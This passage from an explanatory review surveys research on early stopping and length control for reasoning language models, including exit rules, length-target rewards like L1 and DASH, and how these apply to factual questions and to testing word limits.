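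Early stopping could therefore have raised accuracy only slightly. A hypothetical perfect rule, which uses the correct answers to stop each run at its best checkpoint, raised accuracy from 77.3% to 79.1% for the 1.5B model and from 77.5% to 80.0% for a 7B one. Each gain came from two runs, out of 110 for the 1.5B model and 80 for the 7B model. The perfect rule also used 39% fewer tokens. None of the practical rules that Zhou and colleagues replayed beat full reasoning on both accuracy and token use. One based on agreement between answers used 42% fewer tokens on the 1.5B model but lowered its accuracy to 65.5%.

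### Stopping when the model is ready to finish

A reasoning model ends its reasoning by producing a special marker. While the model is still reasoning, a developer can track how this marker ranks among the possible next tokens. Wei, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Spinning Wheels*, used this rank to decide when to stop. Their method checks the rank after each sentence and ends the reasoning if the marker is among the five most probable tokens. It also stops if the rank has been rising quickly or has stayed fairly high for several sentences, for example in the top 20 for three in a row.

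They compared this method with a fixed budget and with DEER, which asks for a trial answer when the model writes a word such as "Wait" and stops if the answer's probability is high enough. The tests were two years of AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. These are the results for Qwen3-32B:

| | Average tokens | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
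|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 12,197 | 82.2% | 65.6% | 69.5% |
| Fixed budget | 8,660 | 78.9% | 55.6% | 65.0% |
| DEER | 11,649 | 81.1% | 66.7% | 69.7% |
| Rank of the marker | 8,592 | 82.2% | 66.7% | 71.2% |
| No reasoning | 2,574 | 21.1% | 17.8% | 60.6% |

The rank method and the fixed budget used about the same number of tokens, but the rank method was more accurate on all three tests, as expected from the example with easy and hard questions.

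On GPQA Diamond, all four Qwen3 models scored 1.7 to 4.6 points higher with the rank method than with full reasoning. Wei and colleagues checked the errors by hand and found that most had appeared after the model first reached the right conclusion. This seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' finding that models rarely lost a right answer, but the type of question may explain the difference. An uncertain model can easily switch to another plausible option on a multiple-choice question, whereas it can often check the result of a calculation.

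### A rule that can commit or abstain

Most exit rules depend on a threshold that someone has tuned on similar problems, and it may not suit a new model or subject. In October 2026, Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, proposed a rule that needs no tuning data and can also give up on a question. It works like a gambler who bets on whether the answer is settling down:

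1. After each paragraph of reasoning, the system makes the model give a trial answer in a separate branch.
2. It counts how many trial answers in a row have been the same, up to eight, and divides by eight. A smoothed version of this number is the stability signal.
3. One gambler bets that the signal will be above its own slow-moving average. Another bets that it will fall.
4. Each gambler starts with a wealth of 1. After each paragraph, the system multiplies it by 1 + λφ, where λ is the share of wealth at stake (at most half) and φ, between −1 and 1, is the outcome of the bet.
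5. If the first gambler's wealth reaches 1/α, the model commits to its current answer. If the second gambler gets there first, it abstains.

If the developer sets α to 0.1, a gambler needs a wealth of 10. If the signal stays 0.4 above its average and the gambler always bets half their wealth, that wealth grows by a factor of 1.2 per paragraph and reaches 10 after 13 paragraphs.

Ville's inequality limits false alarms. If a gambler's bets don't win on average, the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however often the system checks. But as Lee, Han and Kim acknowledge, this guarantee applies to the signal and doesn't limit the share of wrong answers, so setting α to 0.05 does not mean that 95% of the committed answers will be right.

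In tests of three models on four sets of mathematics problems, the rule reached an average accuracy of 57.4% with at most half of the usual tokens, compared with 72.6% for full reasoning. A competing method that used the same stability signal and was tuned on 50 sample problems reached 41.5%. When neither method could abstain, the gap narrowed to 56.7% versus 53.8%. The rule therefore makes better use of a limited number of tokens than the competing method, but its accuracy was still about 15 percentage points below that of full reasoning.

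The rule abstained much more often on problems the model couldn't solve than on those it could. All of these problems had answers, though, so the test doesn't show whether the rule would abstain on unanswerable questions.

### Searching for reasoning that ends sooner

In *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) argue that models can already detect when they have reasoned enough, but that the usual way of picking one token at a time hides this ability. In one example, a model found the correct answer within 500 tokens and then wrote 452 more.

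The SAGE method develops several lines of reasoning in parallel. At each step it samples several continuations of each line, scores every resulting line by the average log-probability of all its tokens, and keeps the few with the highest scores. It stops when one of these lines ends by itself. In an earlier version of the search, the end marker was usually the top-ranked option as soon as it appeared among the candidates. On 100 MATH-500 problems, that earlier version raised a 7B model's accuracy from 84% to 92% and shortened its responses from 3,419 tokens to 2,609.

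The gain may come partly from choosing among several attempts, which could help even if the model couldn't identify a good stopping point. The token counts also leave out the lines the search discarded, so a shorter response didn't necessarily take less computation.

Training can remove the need to search for every answer. Huang and colleagues trained models on groups of eight attempts at each problem, two of them from SAGE. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 91.6% to 93.0%, and responses shrank from 3,871 tokens to 2,141. The same training without SAGE gave 92.0% and 3,219 tokens. Two other methods shortened responses to about 2,100 or 2,200 tokens but lowered accuracy to 87.3% and 88.9%. For the stronger Qwen3-8B, SAGE training nearly halved response length on four sets of mathematics problems, and accuracy changed by between −1.2 and +0.6 points.

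### Length targets in training

L1, which the previous section mentioned for its effect on faithfulness, trains a model to follow a length target in the prompt, such as "Think for 2,000 tokens." Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, used two rewards, where n is the length of the response:

- L1-Exact: (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |target − n|
- L1-Max: 0 if wrong; if correct, 0.5 + 0.0003 × (target − n), kept between 0 and 1

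For a target of 2,000 tokens, the rewards are:

| Response | L1-Exact | L1-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Correct, 2,000 tokens | 1 | 0.5 |
| Correct, 3,000 tokens | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Wrong or "I don't know", 2,000 tokens | 0 | 0 |

L1-Exact rewards a model for filling its budget even if it could have finished sooner, while L1-Max encourages it to save tokens. Neither gives credit for abstaining, so a guess always has at least as high an expected reward as an "I don't know" of the same length. This may partly explain why L1 training made a 1.5B model worse at recognizing that a document didn't contain the answer.

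On mathematics, L1 was 20 to 25 points more accurate than budget forcing at targets of 512 and 1,024 tokens. Budget forcing often cut the model off in the middle of a step, whereas L1 had learned to plan a shorter solution. L1-Max also matched a version of the model trained the same way without a length target. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes the later use of both rewards to train a larger model, with targets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

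Aggarwal and Welleck also tried L1 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. Accuracy was less closely related to length there than on the other tests, probably because long reasoning helps less with such questions. L1 also controlled length less accurately outside mathematics, with average errors of 20% to 40% instead of about 3%.

### Rewarding the useful parts of the reasoning

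A length penalty treats all tokens alike, including those in which a model corrects a mistake. Lee, Dai and colleagues proposed DASH in *Know When to Stop* (July 2026), which rewards or penalizes each part of the reasoning separately. Whenever the model states an answer and then continues reasoning, DASH compares that answer with the correct one.

Suppose a model answers 12 after 800 tokens, changes to the correct answer of 15 after 1,500, and returns to 12 after 3,000. Ordinary training penalizes all 3,000 tokens because the final answer is wrong. DASH rewards the stretch that led from 12 to 15 and penalizes the stretch that led back to 12. The penalty can grow toward the end. DASH also gives the first 800 tokens a small reward because they were part of a run that found the right answer. If a model repeatedly confirms a correct answer, each confirmation earns less than the one before.

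On four sets of mathematics problems, a 4B model's average accuracy was 55.65% before training, 58.13% after training with a standard method, and 59.45% with DASH added to that method. Accuracy rose on three of the sets but fell by 2.8 points on AIME 2025.

Lee, Dai and colleagues also tested a simple bonus for short correct answers. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was 58.5% with the bonus, compared with 61.8% for the same training without it, though the average over the four sets hardly changed. The model also became worse at recovering from wrong intermediate answers. DASH had the opposite effect and sometimes made the reasoning longer. It needs questions with a known answer that a program can find in the text, so it is easier to use for mathematics than for a biography.

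### From mathematics to facts

Almost all of this evidence comes from mathematics. The main exceptions, GPQA Diamond and MMLU, are multiple-choice, unlike a closed-book question about a date. The results about wasted tokens are the most likely to carry over to such questions, because a model that knows a fact usually needs only brief reasoning to recall it.

Stopping once the answer is stable is less likely to work for factual questions. In mathematics, a model that repeats an answer has often checked its calculation, but a model that keeps giving 2005 as the year of an award may only be repeating its first guess. Wei and colleagues saw this even in mathematics, where a Qwen3 model suggested "perhaps 24" and then returned to the same wrong answer through 16 rounds of reflection.

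An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a rule commits to every stable answer and abstains on the rest:

| Out of 100 questions | Mathematics | Obscure dates |
|---|---|---|
| Stable and right | 70 | 30 |
| Stable and wrong | 6 | 35 |
| Unstable, so the rule abstains | 24 | 35 |
| Error rate among answered questions | 8% | 54% |

The rule is the same in both columns, but a stable answer is much weaker evidence about dates. Agreement between separate attempts is probably better evidence than repetition within one attempt, because each separate attempt is generated without access to earlier guesses. Separate attempts can still produce the same error if the model learned it in training.

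On factual questions, the model must also decide whether to answer or abstain, which the comparison of commitment and verdict does not cover. If an answer has a 20% chance of being right now and would still have a 20% chance after more reasoning, the model should stop reasoning, but abstaining may be better than answering.

The option to abstain can also make further reasoning worthwhile when it doesn't improve the answer on average. Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being right, and another 1,000 tokens will move that to either 90% or 10%, with equal probability. The average is still 50%, so if the model gives the same answer either way, its expected accuracy doesn't change. But if a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses one, and abstaining scores zero, the model can answer at 90%, for an expected 0.8 points, and abstain at 10%. The extra tokens are therefore worth 0.4 points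 on average, before any deduction for using them. This gain depends on the model's confidence being accurate after the extra reasoning, which it won't be if the model uses that reasoning only to justify its first guess.

### Designing and testing a limit

Developers should limit reasoning and visible text separately, because a model whose reasoning is cut short may finish its work in the visible answer. Researchers have partly tested this. When Wei and colleagues cut off Qwen3-32B's reasoning at 1,000 tokens on AIME 2024, the model wrote 5,803 tokens in its visible answer. With a cutoff of 2,000, it wrote 3,563. Accuracy was 56.7% in both cases, but the stricter limit led to a longer response overall. Capping the visible answer too would have removed the space the model was using to finish its work. No comparable test seems to exist for factual questions, so extending the advice to them is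 an inference.

Corrections and statements of uncertainty should not count toward a word limit. A prompt could read: "Use at most 30 words. You may go over this to correct the question or to explain what you aren't sure of." This rule is also an inference, drawn from the Phare results. Nobody appears to have measured whether the exemption makes models accept fewer false premises. The closest evidence comes from multiple-choice problems, where simply telling models to abstain when no option was correct reduced wrong choices. The exemption might also make models add unnecessary caveats, so a test should include ordinary questions.

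A developer should test each new limit on answerable questions, questions with a false premise and questions that have no answer, and report the number of correct, wrong and abstained responses for each group. Pointing out a false premise counts as correct. The developer should also separately count responses that a hard cap cut off. Researchers have used each kind of question to find failures that an ordinary accuracy test would miss. Using them together to approve a length setting is an inference from those studies, and no one has validated it.

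The test also has to be large enough. If a new limit switches 10% of answers from right to wrong or wrong to right, the standard error of the change in accuracy is about √(0.1/n) for n questions. That is 2.2 percentage points with 200 questions and 1 point with 1,000. A test of 200 questions could easily miss a real drop of 3 points, the size that led Anthropic to remove its word limits from Claude Code.
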